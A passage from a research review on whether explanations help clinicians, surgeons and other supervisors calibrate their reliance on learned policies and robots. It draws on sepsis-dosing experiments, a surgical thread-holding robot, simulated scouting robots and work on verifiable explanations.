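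She might still be right to refuse. The rules exist partly so that each captain can predict what the other will do, and a left turn could lead the other ship to turn into her path. If the aid calculated the closeness penalty by assuming the other ship would keep its course, her skill would make the explanation more useful, because she would have found a flaw in it that few novices would notice.

This example uses a fixed formula, and the participants in the experiments were psychology students. A learned policy may depart from expert practice in more ways, and for reasons that nobody can list as three penalties. It may also look conventional until a change such as a moved camera makes it fail.

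Showing an explanation only when the robot is about to do something experts wouldn't expect could save them time. A surgeon would see no explanations during a hundred ordinary stitches, then get a short reason before an unusual one. The system would need a good model of what surgeons expect, perhaps like the model of the learner in Lee and colleagues' teaching program. But the surgeon would learn to take silence as a sign that the next stitch was ordinary. If the system failed to recognise an unusual one, she would have less reason to look than if there were no display.

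## How do clinicians and surgeons respond to learned policies that explain themselves?

Most of the professionals in the studies above supervised conventional automation, but researchers have shown intensive care doctors doses recommended by a policy learned from patient records. These studies involve no robots, but the doctors' decisions resemble a surgeon's. Each treatment changes the patient's condition and therefore the next decision, a mistake can kill, and the doctor usually makes the final choice.

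The usual example is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection can make blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient, and doctors with identical information prescribe very different amounts. A learned policy might find patterns that doctors have missed, but it is hard to supervise because there is no agreed answer to check it against.

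### Does an explanation change the dose?

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose hourly doses for patients whose records came from a hospital database. Some of the advice the doctors saw came from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their condition and recommends a dose of each drug for each group.

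For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what earlier doctors had given similar patients, the policy's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The table shows how far their doses differed, in either direction, from those of doctors who saw only the data.

| Doctors also saw | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | Time per patient |
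|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| The policy's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| The recommendation and an explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The policy's recommendations changed prescriptions significantly, with or without an explanation. The explanation itself made no noticeable difference.

This may be because the explanation covered the wrong step. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for his group, which helps explain why the policy put him in that group. It didn't explain why the policy chose a particular dose for that group, which is what a doctor would want to know. Several doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons.

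The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations.

The experiment involved a learned policy and domain experts but no robot. It measured how much doctors relied on the advice, but not whether they relied on it at the right times. To test that, researchers need advice that they know is bad.

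### Stopping an unsafe dose

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, deliberately gave physicians such advice in a simulated hospital ward. The ward had a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of the 38 intensive care physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed both drugs. They then saw an AI's recommendation with explanations and prescribed again.

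Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. Unsafe advice included sharply increasing the vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, so the study had real experts but no learned policy or robot.

The physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. This is close to asking about a takeover, although, as with the still images of Pong, saying yes had no effect. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). That gives a d′ of about 1.5, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. But about 13 unsafe doses would have reached a patient, even though the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme.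 Physicians would probably miss a larger share of subtler errors.

The paper's abstract gives a more impressive comparison, 92% against 29%. The 92% includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the unsafe recommendation. The 29% excludes such requests, although physicians also made them after 36% of safe recommendations. Counted the same way, the figure for safe recommendations would be between 36% and 65%. Asking for help probably prevents some errors, but these numbers don't show that it makes physicians more selective. It is also less practical with a robot, since a surgeon can't consult a colleague about a movement that takes a few seconds.

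Even advice that physicians would have stopped may have influenced them. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after seeing unsafe recommendations, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. Fluid doses showed the reverse, changing by 40 ml per hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But the same weight does more harm when the advice is extreme, because moving even a tenth of the way towards a wildly wrong dose is a large change. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most did tend to ask for a second opinion.

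Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians an AI's treatment recommendations for real sepsis cases. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but they often followed parts of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying others. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation, and a yes-or-no measure of reliance would miss it. A doctor who takes the fluid advice but ignores the vasopressor advice may be supervising the system better than one who accepts or rejects both.

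Festor and colleagues also had the nurse make up to three scripted attempts, in one of each physician's two unsafe cases, to change the physician's mind about stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it, and none did the reverse. The study can't show how often this would happen on a real ward, where a colleague might have better arguments or more authority. Festor and colleagues suspect a short briefing on the system's benefits, limitations and legal status could have prevented both changes.

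### Where the physicians looked

Every physician in the simulation saw explanations, so the rejection rates can't show whether the explanations helped. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for indirect evidence in the eye movements of 19 physicians. These were apparently the half of the simulation's 38 physicians whose gaze the equipment could track, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

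The screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence comparing the expected value of the recommended dose with that of other doses;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI during training.

The physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the increase went to the recommendation. If the physicians were using the explanations to check suspicious advice, they should have looked at those more when the advice was unsafe, but the difference was not reliable (94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice). They also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after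 unsafe advice.

This doesn't show that physicians ignored the explanations. An increase from 75 to 94 is about 25%, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. Physicians may also be able to see at a glance that a dose is far too high, and then have little reason to read further. Explanations might attract more attention when an error is less obvious.

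The design also gave the explanations little chance to help. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers used the same explanations for each patient's safe and unsafe doses, so the explanations contained no new evidence that a dose was unsafe. At best, a physician might have noticed that the reasons didn't fit the dose. A real policy's explanations would normally change with its recommendation.

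Ratings of usefulness were again a poor guide to behaviour. The physicians gave the explanations an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they did not look more at the types they rated higher. They rated the past cases lowest, at 1.4, but looked at them about six times as much as expected from the space they took up on the screen, compared with about three times for the five measurements. This difference may only reflect the amount of text, since the past cases contained more of it and the measurements appeared mostly as a graphic. Physicians can also look longer at an explanation because it interests or confuses them.

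The physicians had no time limit and spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. This gave them a better chance to use explanations to catch a bad decision than a moving robot would allow.

### Inspecting a policy before anyone uses it

Clinicians can instead study a whole policy in advance, away from the patient. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy designed for this purpose. The policy chooses among four options for low blood pressure: no treatment, fluid, vasopressors, or both fluid and vasopressors. It makes a recommendation only where records show that clinicians disagreed.

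To find these situations, the researchers had to define when two patients are similar:

similarity = exp(−Σ (weight × difference)²)

The sum runs over measurements such as blood pressure and urine output, and identical patients score 1. If two patients differ on two measurements, by 0.1 and 0.2 after weighting, their similarity is exp(−0.05), or about 0.951, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.95. If the second difference were 0.3, the similarity would be about 0.905 and the two would not count as similar.

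An algorithm chose the weights that best predicted what clinicians had done. Patients therefore count as similar if they are alike in the ways that seem to have guided treatment. If clinicians had overlooked an important measurement, the method might leave it out too, so the researchers also added measurements that clinicians considered important.

The algorithm then searched for cases in which at least 20 similar patients had received one treatment and at least 20 had received another. It grouped these cases into "decision regions". This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions, few enough for a clinician to examine one by one.

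For each region, the display shows the patients' average measurements, what clinicians did, and what the policy recommends. Further charts show how patients' condition tended to change after each treatment. The researchers trained three versions of the policy, which the display shows side by side. One was rewarded for survival after 30 days, one for a lower estimated risk of death, and one for higher blood pressure.

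| Patients | What clinicians tended to do | What the policy recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline low blood pressure, most other signs not worrying | Vasopressors, with or without fluid | Nothing, under the survival and risk-of-death rewards; the same as clinicians under the blood pressure reward |
| Already on high doses of vasopressors, some also of fluid | Vasopressors, with or without fluid | Both, more often than clinicians |
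| Lowest blood pressure | Divided between options | Nothing, under the risk-of-death and blood pressure rewards |

The first row shows why it helps to compare policies trained with different rewards. Clinicians' decisions matched those of a policy rewarded for correcting low blood pressure, but not those of policies rewarded for keeping patients alive, so the clinicians may have been treating the blood pressure reading itself. A clinician who sees this can ask which goal she has been pursuing, which she would be unlikely to do after reading an explanation of one patient's dose.

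The other two rows contain advice that a clinician should not follow without further investigation. Fluid may build up in the lungs of patients who have already received a lot of it, and the policy seems to give this risk less weight than clinicians do. In the last row, many patients probably died whatever their doctors did, so the policy could have learned that treatment made little difference to its reward. That is not a good reason to withhold treatment from the next patient. The recommendation looks alarming or even absurd to a doctor, but a standard test of the policy's average performance might not reveal it.

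Clinicians' feedback on earlier versions also prompted the researchers to add measurements and focus on patients whose average arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The survival policy's estimated advantage over current practice rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37, on a scale where the estimate for current practice was −0.67. These estimates come from old records, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a good estimate does not guarantee that a policy is safe.

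This display avoids some of the problems with explaining single recommendations. Clinicians read the policy itself rather than a separately fitted decision tree that can misrepresent it, and they can do so without a patient waiting. If experts approve the recommendations and further trials support them, they could become a written guideline that needs no computer at the bedside.

But the policy is this simple partly because it leaves out the size of the dose and the choice of drug. A robot that turns camera images into movements can't reduce its decisions to 19 rows and four options. Its designers might still borrow the idea of looking for places where experts disagree. If half the surgeons demonstrating a task pulled a thread to the left and half to the right, a new user would probably want to see what the robot does there. That moment might not be among the critical states, because they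 don't depend on whether experts agree.

The study involved clinicians and a learned policy but no robot. Zhang and colleagues describe their own inspection and the feedback they received, but they did not compare clinicians who saw the display with clinicians who did not. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can find questionable advice in a readable policy, but it does not measure how often they would do so or whether they would then rely on the policy more appropriately.

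### A surgeon and a robot share the stitching

In surgery, researchers have combined a learned policy, a physical robot and a domain expert, but without explanations. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an inexpensive robot arm to do the job of an assistant who holds the loose thread taut and out of the way while a surgeon closes a wound with a row of stitches. The robot learned from 160 demonstrations that contained less than an hour of movement.

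The researchers compared four policies. The best was π0, a vision-language-action model, which grasped a stationary thread in 15 of 20 attempts. A surgeon then sewed a silicone skin pad in five rounds of five stitches, assisted by a robot running this policy. The robot handled 23 of the 25 successfully. Both failures came on the last stitch of a round, when the gripper approached well off target and the surgeon had to put down an instrument to correct it.

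The robot succeeded more often with the surgeon (92%) than alone (75%), probably because the surgeon could help. Wang and colleagues allowed small adjustments that did not interrupt the work, such as nudging the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. This resembled the clinicians' negotiation, in that the surgeon neither left the robot alone nor took over. A count of takeovers would not include these adjustments, although they may have prevented several failures.

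At the trial's 92% success rate per stitch, a row of 20 stitches would go without interruption only about 19% of the time, assuming each stitch succeeds independently of the others. The trial included only 25 stitches, so the true success rate could easily be well below 92%.

The trial is evidence that a surgeon and a learned policy can cooperate on a simple task. It provides little evidence about trust or reliance, because the researchers measured only whether the stitches succeeded, and none about transparency, because the surgeon saw no explanation or confidence estimate. Wang and colleagues write that further studies are needed to understand how trust develops in such teams.

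The researchers also tested the policies without the blue surgical drape used in all the demonstrations, which exposed the cluttered table underneath. π0 succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts instead of 15, and another policy succeeded in 2 instead of 13. Chance could explain the smaller drop, but not plausibly the larger one. A surgeon has no reason to suspect that a robot needs a blue background to find a thread, so one sentence about this limit before she uses the robot might be more useful to her than an account of why it made each movement.

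### What surgeons say, and what nobody seems to have tested

A brief search of PubMed and preprints found no controlled test of whether explanations improve surgeons' reliance on an autonomous robot, though such a test may exist. The available studies mostly measure the robot's performance or people's opinions of it.

The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists outcomes such as operating time, workload, comfort and confidence for robots that assist a surgeon. In one system, the robot changes speed according to its confidence in what it has recognised. A surgeon might learn to read slow movement as a sign of low confidence, but the outcomes listed for this system concern grasping and placing objects, not whether anyone responded to the change in speed. *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy* (2024) describes a robot that uses a language model to decide how to suction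 blood. Participants watched videos of the robot and judged how human-like its behaviour was. These judgements aren't evidence of calibrated trust, because a robot can behave in a human-like way and still choose the wrong place to suction.

Surveys give less direct evidence about reliance. Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024) collected 197 responses from healthcare workers and potential patients for *Robots for surgeons?*. People with more positive attitudes towards surgical robots were more willing to take part in robotic surgery. The finding is useful for judging whether hospitals and patients will accept the robots, but it doesn't show whether a surgeon would notice when one was about to make a mistake.

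Opinion papers and reviews state confidently that explanations matter. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* says saliency maps and counterfactual explanations are increasingly recognised as necessary for surgeons to understand what a policy intends. *At the cutting edge* urges manufacturers to prioritise explainability and calls for training in recognising a robot's errors and taking over. *Unveiling the Algorithm* argues that without explanations surgeons may either distrust a system or defer to it too readily. These expectations are reasonable but need testing. In the intensive care studies, doctors shifted their doses just as far without an explanation as with one, and most physicians would have stopped unsafe doses even though the explanations gave them little help.

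*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues for calibrated trust and warns that even experienced surgeons may become less vigilant after long reliance on automated recommendations. None of the experiments above could detect such a decline, because each physician's session lasted an hour or less and the suturing trial covered only 25 stitches.

A first test with surgeons could add an alarm like the tissue-pulling robot's to the suturing task. Half the surgeons would hear a warning when the robot's confidence fell, and the other half would work without one. At a failure rate of 8%, each surgeon would need about 125 stitches to see ten failures. Researchers could save time by planting faults, such as a slightly shifted camera, but they would also need to record how often surgeons interrupted the robot when it was working properly. The warning would probably have to be a sound so that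 the surgeon could keep watching the needle.

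## When do explanations expose a robot's mistakes, and when do they make them convincing?

When a suturing robot warns a surgeon, she still has to find out whether anything is wrong. An explanation could help by pointing her to the thread the gripper is about to miss. It could also give her a plausible reason for the movement, so that she allows a bad stitch she would otherwise have stopped. Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether the explanation gives people something they can check.

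### A scout with a broken camera

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations of good and bad advice from their simulated scouting robot. The robot scanned each of eight buildings in a town and told its human teammate whether the building was safe. The teammate then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. A teammate who met danger without the gear died, and the team had to search the whole town again.

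One version of the robot was always right. The other had a broken camera that couldn't detect gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe, and about one in six of its assessments was wrong. Some participants saw only the assessment. Others also saw the robot's confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. The analysis included 140 online participants, each of whom completed three missions with one version of the robot and one type of message. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

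| | No explanation | Confidence | Readings from three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success, but not how often people followed the robot's advice. That overall rate combines right and wrong advice, which we can roughly separate. Following right advice is a correct decision and following wrong advice is an incorrect one, so:

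wrong advice followed = 0.5 + (advice followed − correct decisions) / (2 × error rate)

With confidence statements and an error rate of one in six, people followed an estimated 28% of the wrong advice (0.5 + (0.846 − 0.919) / 0.333), compared with about 57% without an explanation. The share of right advice they followed rose from about 78% to 96%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.3. These figures are approximate, partly because people who died in the simulation revisited some buildings, but they suggest that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

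With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures.

People who saw confidence statements trusted the faulty robot almost exactly as much as the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18). These ratings seem to reflect how well the team did, rather than explanations hiding the fault. Among the 105 people who worked with the faulty robot in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017), those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right, trusted it most. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with correct decisions (0.54) than with how often people followed the robot (0.28).

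In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) found that people who had made more correct choices rated the scouting robot as more benevolent and principled. Their choices could not have changed its advice, because the researchers had scripted its sensor readings.

### Evidence that shares the fault

An explanation is unlikely to expose a mistake if its evidence comes from the part that failed. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports a further group that saw readings from only the chemical sensor and the camera. With the faulty robot, this group completed 43.0% of missions, no better than people who saw no explanation. The results for the other groups match those in the table, so the paper is not an independent replication.

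When the broken camera missed a gunman, the two-sensor explanation stated that the camera had detected no gunmen, so it presented the camera's mistake as evidence that no gunman was there. The microphone could still pick up a suspicious conversation in the same building, which gave people a reason to put on the gear. Similarly, a picture from a surgical robot's misaligned camera might make a badly placed grasp look accurate, while a force reading from the gripper could show that it was holding nothing.

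The microphone may not account for the whole difference. After the two-sensor version failed to help, the researchers ran a second round in which they added the three-sensor and confidence messages and removed some redundant text. They also excluded 18 participants for incomplete data, all from groups with explanations, so the people who remained in those groups may have been more careful on average.

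Confidence statements help people avoid a robot's mistakes but don't show them what caused those mistakes. In *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military academy each completed eight missions with a robot that was wrong about 3 of 15 buildings. The robot stated its confidence in half the missions.

| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
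| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

By the same calculation, students who saw no confidence statements followed nearly all the wrong advice, while those who saw them followed about 35% of it. The students who saw the statements felt they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other students had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Students who saw the statements could survive the mission, but they would have been less useful to a repair technician.

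The confidence figures were also unusually informative. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists them for one mission, in which the robot was 63% confident in each of its three wrong assessments and at least 86% confident in all the others. A student who ignored every assessment below 80% confidence would have made no mistakes. In that mission, 8 of 68 students made exactly these choices. Six others made the same choices except that they also ignored a correct warning of danger given with 86% confidence. By the last mission, 16 of 62 students made no mistakes. Only about half the students in each mission saw confidence figures, so perhaps half of those who could have used the rule followed it perfectly.

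A learned policy's confidence rarely separates its mistakes from its correct actions so clearly. If a policy were 97% confident in a wrong action, people who had learned to trust it above 80% would let it proceed.

Each of these robots planned in a simulation, using a model that the researchers had supplied rather than a policy it had learned. The participants were not domain experts, since only a few had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

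*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) describes a later experiment in which 148 online participants searched 45 buildings with a robot that learned by reinforcement. One group saw no explanations, a second saw the reasons for each assessment, and a third saw those reasons and what the robot had learned from the result. The reasons came from a decision tree that represented the robot's current policy. Gurney and colleagues report that the third group followed the robot more often and made more correct decisions than either of the others. After a mistake, the robot might tell this group that it would make the same recommendation if its sensors gave the same readings again, which may have helped by telling people what to expect next. The experiment had a learned policy but no physical robot or domain experts, and all participants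 worked with a robot of the same ability.

### When a check is worth making

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI's answer is that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws a path, the person can trace it in a few seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, although the maze might still have another way out.

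Whether an explanation lets people verify an AI's answer depends on the question. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just a path to that one. Similarly, a line drawn over the tissue could show a surgeon that the needle will miss a blood vessel, but not that the robot has chosen the best place for the stitch.

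Many explanations give a credible reason for a wrong answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The driving model made the same kind of mistake when it justified a left turn by citing a green light for traffic going straight. A passenger who checked only whether that light was green would have found the stated reason true.

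An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer. The person may then reject the answer, or have to solve the problem from scratch, in which case the explanation has saved her no time.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. For example, a path out of a maze is useful even if the AI found its answer another way. They accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. That understanding matters more to someone who supervises the same robot every day.

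Checking also has to be worth the effort:

value of checking = chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × loss from an error

In a hypothetical example, a robot makes an error in 5% of its actions. Each uncaught error does 100 units of harm, and checking an action takes the supervisor time and attention equivalent to 1 unit. If an explanation lets her catch 60% of the errors, checking an action prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm on average, so she should check. If it lets her catch only 10%, checking prevents 0.5 units and she shouldn't. She breaks even if she catches 20%.

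Checking is also worth less if the robot improves. At an error rate of 1%, it is worth only 0.6, even with the better explanation. A supervisor who stops reading explanations from a very reliable robot may be choosing sensibly, although she will then miss its rare failures.

An explanation can also be worse than none. Suppose the supervisor could catch 40% of the errors just by watching the robot, also at a cost of 1. Watching is then worth 2 per action, for a net gain of 1. If reading a fluent explanation distracts her from the robot and she catches only 10%, she has a net loss of 0.5. She would do best to ignore the explanation, but she may not know how many errors it has made her miss.

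Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefits. In five studies with a total of 731 participants, people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and that overreliance is not inevitable. The studies measured reliance on advice about a puzzle, not on a robot.

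This way of thinking also raises a problem for the usual definition of overreliance. If a robot is right 99.999% of the time and its supervisor 60%, she would be sensible to rely on it, yet that definition counts her decision as overreliance on the rare occasion when it fails. Fok and Weld would instead judge her decision by whether she could expect the robot to do better than she would. The objection matters less when researchers compare two displays over many cases, because a display that provides better information should still reduce the number of uncaught errors.

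### Why the evidence from decision aids is discouraging

Most experiments on explanations and reliance concern decision aids, which give advice on a case and leave the decision to a person. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations for these aids, on tasks such as predicting apartment prices, detecting fake reviews and treating sepsis. They ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

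| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tests | Person and AI together beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory very well, but the fit may be weaker evidence than it seems. They decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably after reading the results, and there were only five successes. The standard for success is also demanding, because the person and the AI together must outperform each of them alone. An explanation could help people catch more errors without meeting that standard.

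Two of the three exceptions come from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who tested explanations for judging the sentiment of reviews and for logical reasoning. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, even when they saw only its recommendation and confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation that persuades people to accept everything the AI recommends can look like an improvement. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and people working alone are right 70% of the time. The explanation would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, but nobody would be supervising the AI. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy to 60%. Explanations therefore need testing with a bad policy as well as a good one.

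By contrast, an explanation that people can verify can make even a poor AI useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person classifies 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%. If she can tell without effort when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself. Together they get 82% right (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

It is uncertain how far the findings about decision aids apply to a robot that acts in real time. A robot keeps acting unless someone intervenes, whereas a case handled with a decision aid stays undecided until a person acts. An explanation that merely reassures people could therefore lead to overreliance more easily with a robot. People also have less time to check.

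However, a robot's plan often concerns objects that the supervisor can see. She can compare a planned path with the scene almost as easily as she could trace a path through a maze. She may also learn within seconds whether the robot succeeded, whereas a judge who follows advice about reoffending may wait years to learn whether it was right. So people probably tend to accept bad advice from robots too, but the effect may differ in size. The 29 tests can't settle this because none involved a robot moving in real time, including the test with the scouting robot, which waited while its teammate decided what to wear.

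Supervisors who have no time to read during a task can prepare beforehand, although this can make them too cautious. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of preparing 60 people for a fast-paced surveillance task with a software agent. Some read documentation about the agent, some trained alongside it, and some had no preparation. The most useful information was how the agent made decisions and what it did better or worse than a person. Those who read the documentation adopted sophisticated team strategies fastest, but also avoided risks, which prevented high scores. The study suggests that some information is better given before the task, but it did not test explanations of individual decisions.

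### Reasons that a language model invented

Language models can write explanations for robots that cannot explain themselves, but the explanations may contain false statements. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a simulated search and rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The paper's own method gives a language model the rules that led to an action, taken from a decision tree fitted to the agent's policy. A simpler method gives it only examples of what the agent did in various situations.

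Forty participants gave 1,106 answers about which of two explanations better helped them understand the agent. They could see what the agent did next, so they had a chance to check the explanations. They generally preferred the explanations based on the decision tree. Half of the explanations from the simpler method contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, but when participants compared that method's explanations with the decision-tree ones, invented content made no significant difference to their preference.

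Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed the inventions, or may have found the explanations equally helpful anyway. The result may also be statistical, because people already preferred the competing explanation, which left less room for inventions to reduce preference for the explanations that contained them. The study had no physical robot or domain experts, and it measured opinion rather than reliance, so it doesn't show that anyone would have let a robot make a mistake.

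The language model's errors are more worrying for supervisors. Without the decision tree's rules, it tended to assume that the agent would clear rubble or treat victims as soon as it found them, but some agents explored every room first. In 20 situations where either strategy could explain the current move, the language model never identified the exploring strategy without the rules, but did so 90% of the time with them.

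People also often assumed that the agents did what a sensible robot would do. A language model that explains a robot's actions on that assumption may therefore confirm its supervisor's expectations in the cases where they are wrong. An expert surgeon would find nothing odd in the explanation "moving left to avoid the vessel", because that is why she would have moved left. To expose the mistake, the display would need to show something she could check, such as the robot's estimate of the vessel's position.

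### Thinking first and asking later

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the robot's may make them less likely to accept a bad explanation. Fok and Weld cite evidence that seeing an explanation first can anchor people's judgement. In the apartment-price experiments, people who made an initial estimate also seemed better at noticing an odd apartment. A surgeon could similarly mark where she would put the next stitch before seeing where the robot plans to put it. If the two points were far apart, she would know to look more closely.

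Fok and Weld call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, and note that it can improve accuracy but may take more time and effort or leave users less satisfied. With a robot, these drawbacks could make it impractical. A surgeon who has to plan every stitch saves much less work by using a robot. She might also become attached to her own choice and reject a better one from the robot, which would replace overreliance with underreliance.

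The system could instead present evidence for and against several actions without recommending any. The surgeon would then have to compare them, and a single persuasive reason would have less influence. But somebody has to choose before the robot can move, so this approach suits planning an operation better than carrying it out.

Showing reasons only on request would save time during ordinary work, and a supervisor who never saw a misleading reason couldn't be persuaded by it. In a small second study by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants could question the language model. They found this helpful when the agent acted unexpectedly, but not when it acted as they expected. Explanations on request won't help when a wrong action looks normal, because the supervisor has no reason to ask. Fok and Weld also warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort to use, and can reinforce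 people's biases.

A system could ask for the surgeon's judgement only when an alarm suggests that something is wrong. Suppose that thinking first takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4 per action and lets her catch 60% of errors. With the earlier error rate of 5% and loss of 100 per error, doing this for every action would prevent an average loss of only 3 per action, so it wouldn't be worth the effort. Now suppose the alarm is about as good as the one based on disagreement between two copies of a policy, which sounds for 63% of failures and 19% of successes. It would sound for about 21% of actions, and about 15% of those would be errors. Thinking first would then prevent an average loss of about 9 per alarm (0.15 × 0.6 × 100), which is more than the effort of 4. But the surgeon would catch only about 38% of all errors, because the alarm would miss many of them.
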